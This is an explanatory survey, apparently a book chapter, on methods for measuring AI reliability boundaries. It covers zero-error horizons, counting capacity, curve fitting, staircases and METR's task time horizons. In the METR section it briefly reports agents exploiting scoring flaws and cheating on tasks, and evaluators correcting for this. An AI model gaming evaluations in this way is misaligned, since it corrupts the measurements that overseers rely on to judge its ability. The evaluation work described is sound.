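The ranking of the models also changes with the prompt. With the calculator prompt, the 32-billion version reached 46 and the 72-billion version 40. The 14-billion version beat the 72-billion one on two of the five prompts and tied with it on a third. So the gap between 33 and 42, which Sato uses to show that the horizon separates two models with equal accuracy, depends partly on the choice of prompt. The 72-billion version is probably still somewhat more dependable than the 32-billion one, since it had the higher horizon on the other four prompts.

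For critical uses, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and adopting the lowest result. This sensible approach produces the paper's rules of thumb, such as trusting the 72-billion version up to 40. But each new prompt can only lower the minimum, and five short prompts are a small sample of what users type. A multiplication in the middle of a long financial calculation differs from all of them. The comparison also covers only Qwen2.5. If GPT-5.2's 126 were at the top of a range proportionally as wide as the 14-billion version's, its lowest horizon would be about 76, too low to cover all two-digit products.

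Greedy decoding also matters, because many deployed systems sample tokens at random instead. Suppose a correct answer takes two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding will always produce the correct answer, but random sampling will produce it only 36% of the time, even though the instance is inside the horizon.

Differences in computation can also change an answer. When Sato ran the same model with a faster method that did the arithmetic in a different order, results changed slightly on fewer than 1% of instances. The horizons stayed the same, but a single changed answer could have lowered a horizon. Sato advises keeping the test and production environments consistent, which is difficult for a customer who uses a model on someone else's servers.

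The most obvious objection to the horizon is that a single error can change it drastically. In Sato's example, a model has a horizon of 100, and a slightly altered version makes one mistake at size 10, so its horizon falls to 9. Sato replies that an alarm should be sensitive, and that accuracy is too stable to reveal a small but dangerous gap. This is a good answer if the horizon is used as an alarm, since the mistake is real and a user may want to know about it. It is less convincing if the horizon is used to compare models or measure progress, because the fall from 100 to 9 would look like a huge loss of ability when only one answer had changed. Reporting the number of errors at each size alongside the horizon would largely solve this problem.

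### Worst-case and average-case boundaries

The zero-error horizon is a worst-case boundary, while boundaries based on a success rate are average-case. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) shows how much the two can differ.

Researchers gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were. They tried every length once, in ascending order, and marked an answer right only if it was exact. They then looked for the length that best separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. They call this length the counting capacity, and it corresponds to roughly 50% reliability.

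The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 apart from a few isolated slips, then failed within a narrow range. In 284 of the 296 measurements (some models had separate runs with and without reasoning), the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, so stopping at the first error would have given a lower boundary in nearly every case.

Suppose a model can count correctly up to 317, except for random errors at 1% of lengths. It has about a 4% chance of reaching 317 without an error, and half the time its first error will come before length 70. A worst-case boundary would mostly reflect where the first random error happened to fall. The average-case boundary would be close to 317, but it would not show that the model occasionally miscounts a short list.

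For counting, the required success rate makes little difference to the measured capacity as long as it isn't close to 100%. Dai and Fan found that accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the capacity. The 80% and 20% boundaries would therefore be close together, but a zero-error boundary could be far below both.

Average-case boundaries also depend on how the task is presented. One model in the study could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Using a fixed prompt is therefore a limitation of both kinds of boundary, not just Sato's. The average-case boundary is more stable across repeated measurements, because one accidental error hardly moves it. When Dai and Fan repeated the scan around the boundary five times, the results usually varied by a few percent, although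 a single scan could differ from the others by 20 to 30%.

Bie and colleagues found that models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. A smooth curve fitted to such data can miss a drop in accuracy at a moderate length, while a first-error search would stop there. They also found that carry mistakes are largely independent, with each difficult carry about equally likely to go wrong. With errors of this kind, chance partly determines which sum ends the search, so a second run may end at a different one.

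### The cost of checking everything

The number of tests in an exhaustive search grows quickly with the size of the task. There are n² products up to n × n, but 2^(n+1) − 2 strings of 0s and 1s up to length n, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of tests. The number of possible graphs grows even faster, from 1,024 on five labelled nodes to 32,768 on six and more than two million on seven.

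One way Sato speeds up the check is with a technique called teacher forcing. A model normally writes an answer such as 1204 one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each token. Sato instead gives the model the whole line "28 × 43 = 1204" and checks in one pass whether each token of the answer would have been the model's most probable choice. This could wrongly reject a model that would have written "1,204", so the program returns to normal generation whenever a mismatch might be only a difference in format.

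The program also tests several sizes at once to keep the graphics card busy, and it processes the shared wording of the prompt only once. A method called FlashTree also shares the work on products that start the same way, such as 1 × 2 and 1 × 3.

Together, these methods cut the search for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 2.7 seconds to 0.23 on one graphics card, a speed-up of about 11 times. The search for the 7-billion-parameter version became six times faster. For the smallest version, the search became slower because the model failed on the first product and the extra preparation was wasted. Most of the speed-up requires direct access to the model's internal computations, which customers of closed models don't have.

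A tenfold speed-up also helps only modestly. In the same computing time, a tester could check products about three times as large or binary strings about three characters longer, but not graphs with even one more node.

The fastest method checked all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 on the 7-billion version in about 11 seconds. At that rate, checking every product of numbers with up to four digits would take about 32 hours. Going up to nine digits would take around 36 million years, even if long products took no more time than short ones. The tester's budget would therefore run out before a good enough model made an error, and the model's horizon would remain unknown. This is a practical limit on Sato's argument that the horizon can't become obsolete because the test has no fixed maximum size.

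Sato expects that solving this problem will require mathematical or formal methods, which prove a system correct without running every instance. Such proofs already exist for small, specially built networks. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes networks that a language model writes from a specification. One of them applies the Luhn formula, the checksum on payment card numbers, to strings of 16 digits. The proof that it is correct groups strings that leave the calculation in the same state. There are only 145 states, so the proof covers all 10^16 strings in 0.11 seconds.

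*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives a proof that covers every task size. The system adds a small trained layer to a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model reads statements about family relations, and the layer combines them to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. Two finite checks on the layer's weights determine whether it will answer correctly for any number of statements, provided that nobody in them is their own ancestor. All 23 layers that had learned the task passed. The proof covers only the added layer, so the answer can still be wrong if the language model misreads a sentence.

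## Estimating the boundary from repeated trials

Most tasks have too many instances to check one by one, and few systems have a proof that covers the rest. Testers therefore usually draw a random sample of instances at several sizes and estimate how the success rate changes with size. They can fit a curve to the results, set a pass mark for each size, or use each result to choose the next size to test.

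### Fitting a curve to fixed sizes

Suppose a tester gives a system 20 new instances at each of five sizes. The system solves 20 at size 4, 19 at size 8, 15 at size 16, 8 at size 32 and 2 at size 64. Because the sizes double each time, it's convenient to use their base-2 logarithms, which go up by 1 at each step.

The tester assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as log2(n) rises. A program then finds the line that makes the observed results most probable, a method known as logistic regression. Here the line is roughly

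log-odds = 8.0 − 1.7 log2(n)

The fitted curve gives success rates of 99%, 95%, 77%, 38% and 10% at the five sizes, close to the observed rates of 100%, 95%, 75%, 40% and 10%. METR fits the same kind of curve to software tasks, measuring size by the time a human takes to complete the task.

To find a boundary, the tester sets the left side of the equation to the log-odds of the chosen reliability level and solves for n. At 50% the log-odds are 0, so log2(n) is 8.0 / 1.7, or about 4.7, and n is about 26. At 99% the log-odds are about 4.6, so log2(n) is about 2 and n is about 4.

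| Reliability level | Boundary | Rough 95% interval | Boundary if the line uses n instead of log2(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26 | 21–33 | 32 |
| 80% | 15 | 11–20 | 17 |
| 95% | 8 | 5–13 | 1 |
| 99% | 4 | 2–8 | None |

The intervals widen relative to the boundary towards the bottom of the table. The upper end is about 1.6 times the lower end at 50% reliability and 4 times at 99%. All four intervals are valid only if the straight line is the right shape. The last column shows the boundaries if the log-odds instead fall in a straight line with n itself. That curve fits the data somewhat less well, but 100 trials aren't enough to rule it out. The 50% and 80% boundaries change only a little, but the 95% boundary drops from 8 to 1. There is no 99% boundary, because the curve reaches only about 95% even at size zero.

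The boundaries for high success rates are so fragile because the data provide little information about the top of the curve. The system solved all 20 instances at size 4, but a system with a 90% success rate would do that about 12% of the time. The estimate of 99% at size 4 comes mostly from fitting the assumed curve to the failures at sizes 16 to 64 and extending it to smaller sizes. If the system also failed a random 3% of instances at every size, perhaps by misreading the question, the results would probably look much the same. The 50% boundary would hardly move, but no size would meet a 99% requirement.

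Other researchers assume a different curve altogether. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on 100 random instances at each of 12 sizes. They fitted an exponential curve, which in its simplest form is

p(n) = e^(−n/ν)

In their full version, the success rate can start below 100% and level off above zero, which allows for lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. On the task of adding n whole numbers, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Laber and colleagues treat ν as a rough estimate of the task size a model can typically solve, although in the simple form the success rate at that size is only 37%.

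In the simple form, the largest model's 50% boundary would be about 252 numbers and its 99% boundary fewer than 4. The 50% boundary of a curve of this form is always 69 times its 99% boundary, whereas the ratio in the worked example is less than 7. Converting a 50% boundary into a 99% one therefore requires knowing which curve is right, and results from the middle of the range may not be enough to tell.

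### How many trials high reliability needs

A tester who doesn't want to rely on the shape of the curve can run many more trials at the task size that matters. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − e)^N. This chance is 5% when e is about 3/N, so after N trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate at that size is below roughly 3/N.

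Twenty successes in a row show only that the error rate is below about 15%. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 475 trials in total to support the 99% claim.

The system also has to be considerably better than the level the test is meant to establish. A system with a true success rate of exactly 99% would get through 300 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

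These figures assume that every trial uses a new instance. Language models often fail consistently, so running one instance 300 times provides very little evidence about others of the same size.

### A pass mark at each size

The tester can also skip the curve and report the largest size at which the observed success rate reaches a pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, the system in the worked example passes at sizes 4 and 8 and fails at size 16, where it solved 75% of the tasks. Its reported boundary is 8, although the fitted curve put the 80% boundary at 15. This method can't report a boundary between 8 and 16 because the tester only doubled the size each time and tested nothing in between.

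A result near the pass mark can easily change between pass and fail when the test is repeated. If the true success rate at size 16 is 77%, as the fitted curve suggests, the system will solve at least 16 of 20 instances about half the time. A second test would be roughly as likely to put the boundary at size 16 as at size 8.

The best-known result of this kind is the "effective context length" of language models. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and developers often advertise it. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that window 17 models could actually use. They used 13 artificial tasks, including finding a number hidden in a long text, following a chain of variable names and picking out the most frequent words. The prompts ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length.

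The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had an advertised window of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of 64,000, because it averaged 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4% at the longest length tested, so its effective length was above 128,000. Only about half of the models passed at 32,000 tokens, although all were advertised as handling at least that much.

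With so many examples, the choice of pass mark affects the result here more than chance does. GPT-4's effective length would have been 128,000 tokens with a pass mark of 80% and 32,000 with a pass mark of 90%.

The RULER results are old, but newer models also lose accuracy in long contexts. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents in settings whose written descriptions can be made longer. At 8,000 tokens, most models exceeded 70% accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. From about 32,000 tokens, the best closed models pulled ahead of the open ones, and in the longer settings they were two to three times as accurate.

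A model's effective length also depends on the task. The artificial tasks in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) all use prompts of 128,000 tokens. Several models did quite well on the basic versions, but all the models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored much lower on harder ones. A model could therefore have an effective length above 128,000 tokens on one task and far below that on another.

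### Curves that dip and recover

Sometimes a system does worse at one size than at the next larger one, which can easily happen by chance. Suppose a system has a 90% success rate at ten different sizes, and a tester runs 12 trials at each. The chance that at least one size scores below 80% is about 69%, so stopping at the first score below an 80% pass mark will often give too small a boundary. With 100 trials per size, the chance falls to about 1%.

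One remedy is to fit the closest curve that never rises, known as an isotonic fit. Wherever a larger size scores higher than a smaller one, the fit averages them. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how many dots nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) could count. Its measure, R80, is the largest number of dots at which the fitted accuracy is still at least 80%.

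When the models answered directly, R80 ranged from 3 dots for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original images had at most 60 dots, and the two Gemini models were still at or near 80% accuracy at that size. Statisticians call such a result censored because it gives only a lower limit on R80. To find where their accuracy dropped, Jia and colleagues added images with 80 to 200 dots.

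A bootstrap gave the uncertainty in each model's boundary. A program repeatedly drew a new sample from the images at each dot count, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the boundary. The 95% interval ran from 100 to 200 dots for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro was wider because its accuracy dipped at one count in the middle of the range, and in some of the new samples the dip was deep enough to lower the boundary to 50.

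An isotonic fit can also hide a real weakness. For the earlier system that scores 99%, 95%, 70% and 90% at sizes 1 to 4, with equal numbers of trials, the fit replaces the last two scores with 80% each and moves the 80% boundary from size 2 to size 4. That is reasonable if the 70% was bad luck, but wrong if the system has trouble with size 3. A logistic fit has the same problem, since its curve can only fall. More flexible curves, such as splines, can follow a dip but need more data.

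Some dips look real. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports how accurately models checked claims against evidence placed in prompts of different lengths. The accuracy of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, fell to a low point at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. The two models aren't independent evidence because they come from the same family, but a dip at the same length in both is less likely to be due to chance than a dip in one.

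If performance dips at one size, the tester should test that size again with fresh instances. If the dip persists, the boundary lies below that size, and the tester should report that the system recovers at larger sizes.

### Searching for the boundary

Testing at fixed sizes wastes trials on sizes where the result is nearly certain. In the worked example, the 20 trials at size 4 and the 20 at size 64 provide little information about where the system's success rate crosses 50%. Researchers who study human perception often use a staircase instead, which makes the task harder after success and easier after failure. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) explains that a staircase needs fewer trials than fixed levels do when researchers need only one threshold.

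A simple staircase moves up to a larger task after each success and down to a smaller one after each failure, so it settles where success and failure are equally likely. On yes-or-no questions, guessing alone reaches that success rate. A two-up, one-down staircase moves up only after two successes in a row and down after any failure. If p is the chance of success on one trial, the chance of two in a row is p², so the staircase settles where p² is one half and p is about 71%.

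Here is how such a search might go for the system in the worked example, with the size doubling or halving at each step:

1. The system solves two instances at size 4, then two at size 8, and moves up to 16.
2. At size 16 it solves one and fails one, so it drops back to 8.
3. It solves two at size 8 and two at size 16, and moves up to 32.
4. It fails its first attempt at size 32, and the search turns down again.

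The search changed direction at sizes 16, 8 and 32. Their average on the logarithmic scale is 16, while the fitted curve puts the 71% boundary at about 18. The search took 11 trials instead of 100, but a search this short could easily have ended further from the curve's estimate.

Real staircases use more turns and smaller steps. *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) had people judge which way a sound was circling around them, which was harder at faster speeds. The step size started at 15% of the initial speed and halved after the staircase's third and fifth changes of direction. Each staircase ended after 12 changes or 60 trials. One participant made so many mistakes at low speeds that the procedure called for a negative speed, and the researchers had to exclude three of that person's staircases. A search for an AI system's boundary can similarly call for a task smaller than the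 scale allows if the system keeps failing small tasks.

A staircase can target other success rates by using steps of different sizes. The moves balance when the target rate p times the upward step equals (1 − p) times the downward step, so for 75% the downward step has to be three times as large. High success rates still require many trials. To settle at 99%, a staircase with equal steps would need 69 successes in a row before each move up. The method also relies on success falling steadily with task size. If success dips at one size and recovers at larger ones, the search can get stuck below the dip.

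A tester can choose the most informative test item at each point instead of following a fixed rule for moving up or down in difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) does this for language models with the Rasch formula, in which an item gives p(1 − p) information about ability, where p is the model's chance of success. This is highest when p is 0.5, and an item that the model solves 99% of the time gives only 4% as much. After several trials on one item, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next item. It starts from a weak initial guess about ability because the estimate would otherwise become infinite if the model passed or failed every early trial.

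Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, used a looser version of this idea to study why models fail at logic problems. To get enough right and wrong answers from each model, they looked for difficulty levels at which it succeeded 30% to 90% of the time. They call this band an ad hoc rule, not a general definition of a capability boundary.

### Stable Counting Capacity

Stable Counting Capacity, Dai and Fan's first measure of how far language models can count, combines a pass mark with an adaptive search (*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, May 2026). The search starts with lists of about 32 items. A program picks 16 random lengths within 20% of 32 (roughly 26 to 38) and asks the model to count the items in a list of each length. It then divides the average error by 32.

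If the result is below 5%, the model passes and the length doubles to 64, then 128, and so on. The range of random lengths widens in proportion. After the first failure, the program narrows the gap by testing lengths between the largest pass and the smallest failure. A model that fails at 32 scores "below 32".

Varying the lengths makes it hard to pass by guessing. Dai and Fan calculate in the supplement to *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models* that a model that always gives the best fixed guess would be off by about 10% on average. Its error would be below 5% on a single list about a quarter of the time, but its average error over 16 lists would be below 5% only about once in 4,000 attempts.

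The later version of their work, which reported the median capacity of 50 items, replaced the 5% rule with one that requires most answers to be exact. The two rules give very different results for some models:

| Model | Average error below 5% | Exact answer more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580–627 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,536 | 580–620 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618–622 |
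| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 174–208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 352 | 518 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 113–152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Below 32 | 12 |

(Ranges in the last column cover runs with and without written reasoning.)

The 5% rule can be lenient. At a length of 2,000, a model could miss every count by 90 items and still pass. Claude Opus seems to lose almost two thirds of its counting ability between versions 4 and 4.6 under this rule, but it loses none under the exact rule.

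The same rule heavily penalizes occasional large errors. If a model gets 15 lists exactly right and misses one by 80% of the length, its average error is 5% and it fails. Dai and Fan found that models that lose count often jump to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, which may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better under the exact rule.

The lowest scores need careful interpretation. About a quarter of the 126 model variants scored below 32. Gemma 3 27B appears twice in the results, once with 36 and once below 32, so a single round of 16 lists may account for the difference. Two other low scores, for Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, probably had nothing to do with counting. When Dai and Fan returned to these models, the provider's server returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare number. A testing program could easily mistake this error for an empty answer.

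The newer method gives a 95% interval for each boundary, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting one set of answers. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the interval was 350 to 373, while five later scans gave boundaries from 290 to 394. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the interval was 315 to 320, but five partial rescans all gave boundaries between 370 and 424, even though the temperature was zero. For a model on someone else's servers, repeating the whole measurement shows the error better than applying a formula to one run.

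## Human working time as the scale of size

Unlike a list of letters, most real work has no obvious size. A programmer can spend two days finding a bug and then fix it by changing one line, or write two hundred lines of routine code in an hour. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of how hard a job is. The number of steps is not much better, because it depends on who does the job and how.

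METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a task by the time skilled people need to complete it. This scale works for very different kinds of tasks and has no upper limit in principle. It can also be used to compare models that no ordinary benchmark could, such as GPT-2 (2019), which could do almost nothing useful, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

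Human time is a good measure of task size only if AI systems do worse on tasks that take people longer, and on average they do. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates.

The method is close to item response theory, which normally estimates each question's difficulty from the test takers' answers and so puts difficulty and ability in abstract units. Kwa and colleagues based difficulty on people's working times instead, so a system's ability is expressed in minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian regard this link to an outside scale as the method's key idea, and note that the Lexile Framework had already done something similar for reading.

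### Timing the people

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Neither had tasks short enough for the oldest models, so METR wrote 66 single-step tasks, called SWAA, that take people between 1 and 30 seconds.

| Human time | Example task |
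|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trades by writing custom code for a graphics card |

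METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They had about five years of experience on average, and generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

If several people completed a task, METR combined their times with the geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. For times of 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less, and it matches the rest of the method, which works with the logarithm of time. One of the paper's main authors estimated in a later note for METR that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

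METR doesn't count failed attempts towards a task's human time, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This excludes almost half the data from the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, where people succeeded on 286 of 558 attempts. But if someone gives up after ten hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changes the rate of growth.

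In RE-Bench, by contrast, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR gave each task a human time of eight hours and counted an AI run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

When a task has no usable human times, perhaps because nobody finished it, METR relies on an expert's estimate. It did this for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite, about one in eight, and for 29% of the tasks in the larger 2026 suite. The other 2026 tasks typically had about four human attempts each.

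Long tasks are the hardest to time because people's working hours are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing just two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

### Running the AI systems

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, which its staff use to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a misread tool call. They then run the resulting agent on a separate, larger set of test tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, while METR's more recent procedure uses six runs. Each run has a limit on tokens and time.

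A program scores the result. Many tasks have only a right or wrong outcome, and METR converts the others to pass or fail with a threshold based on human performance. For HCAST tasks, the agent has to reach the same target score as the people did. Staff also look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores.

The tasks come in families, such as several versions of the same data-conversion problem. An agent that can do one member of a family can often do the others, so ten related tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√k, where k is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a task that stands alone. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give the family a weight of 16, and counting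 every family equally. The 228 tasks in the 2026 suite belonged to 79 families.

### From the results to a time horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is a task's human time and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

The number α represents how capable the agent is. Each doubling of the time a human needs for a task lowers the agent's log-odds of success by β.

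The time horizon at reliability level q is the value of t at which p equals q. Writing logit q for log(q / (1 − q)), the steps are:

1. Replace p with q, which gives logit q = α − β log2(t).
2. Rearrange to get log2(t) = (α − logit q) / β.
3. Raise 2 to the power of both sides, which gives t = 2^((α − logit q) / β).

At 50% reliability, logit q is 0 and the horizon is 2^(α/β). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of this 50% horizon, h, with log-odds of β(log h − log t).

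Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is about 60 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. With t in minutes, α is then about 3.5. These values give the model an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes and predicted success rates of 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks.

This decline is very gradual, since tasks would have to become about 25 times longer for success to fall from 80% to 20%. When Dai and Fan tested how far models can count, the same fall took place over a range only a tenth as long as the model's counting capacity. The difference is partly because lists of the same length are nearly interchangeable, while two hour-long software tasks can have almost nothing in common. An agent will complete some four-hour tasks easily and be unable to complete some ten-minute tasks, which flattens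 the curve.

### Why METR reports 50% and 80% but not 99%

The formula gives a horizon for any reliability level below 100%. In the example, the 99% horizon is about 18 seconds. If the model instead had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, the same 60-minute horizon at 50% would imply a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds. Distinguishing these curves would require very precise results on tasks shorter than a minute.

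The 66 SWAA tasks were the only ones in the 2025 suite that took under a minute. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates jumped between these and the longer HCAST tasks. A multiple-choice question about file names doesn't test the same thing as a short job with tools, so a 99% horizon would reflect METR's choice of short questions more than how dependably a system works. Kwa and colleagues don't claim to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

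The later author's note for METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A tester also needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a 99% claim at a single task size. The full 2026 suite had 228 tasks across all lengths.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

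Even the 80% horizon depends partly on how a model does on much longer tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a new model does as well as an old one on short tasks but much better on very long ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and may cross 80% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon can therefore fall even though the new model is no worse at anything. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR had too few tasks to fit one for each model with much confidence.

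In the 2025 study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. They might, but the similar doubling times are weak evidence for this. If β is about the same for every model, the formula makes each model's 80% and 99% horizons a fixed fraction of its 50% horizon, so all three have to grow at the same rate. The match shows that the middle of the curve kept roughly the same steepness, but it provides little information about rare failures on easy tasks.

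### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon is measured in human working time. The AI's own working time doesn't enter the calculation, though people often take the horizon to be how long a system can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can write a whole program at once and have to look up fewer things. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in 20 minutes, or run for a day without making progress.

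METR's longer tasks are meant to be single pieces of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem. A tester can't create such a task by joining short ones together. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

An AI system with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

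People should therefore not delegate every task that falls below the horizon. According to a note written for METR, some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The 50% horizon is the wrong measure for those jobs, and METR doesn't have a horizon for the success rates they require.

How long a task takes depends on who does it, and METR timed skilled contractors who were seeing each project for the first time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents' success rates on these issues were about what the contractors' times would predict, so METR suggests interpreting the horizon as the working time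 of a new hire or freelancer.

The figure also covers only the kinds of work in the suite, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR applied the same method to other fields and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

### From one hour to the end of the scale

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the best model it had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

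The horizons of individual models were much less certain than the overall trend. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% interval ran from 28 to 94 minutes. METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap that redraws the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs on each task, and refits the curve each time. If a new draw includes easier tasks, every model's horizon rises together, so the errors mostly cancel when comparing models. The interval for the 2019 to 2025 growth rate was narrower, from one doubling every 166 days to one every 240 days.

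By the end of 2025, the best models were solving most of the tasks. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could cheat on. That brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

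METR then measured some of the same models again:

| Model | 2025 suite, minutes | January 2026 suite, minutes | 95% interval, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR had changed its set of tasks and moved its tests to different software, and it found that the new tasks and chance variation between runs explained most of the differences between the old and new estimates. All the new estimates are within or close to the old margins of error, which are wide enough to include large changes.

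The new tasks also made growth look faster, because they lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing which tasks to include. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the change in tasks, although both suites showed faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period.

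The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly saturated the test. Cotra also reports that of 19 software tasks METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures at the top of the scale, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of tasks, many of which have only an estimated human time.

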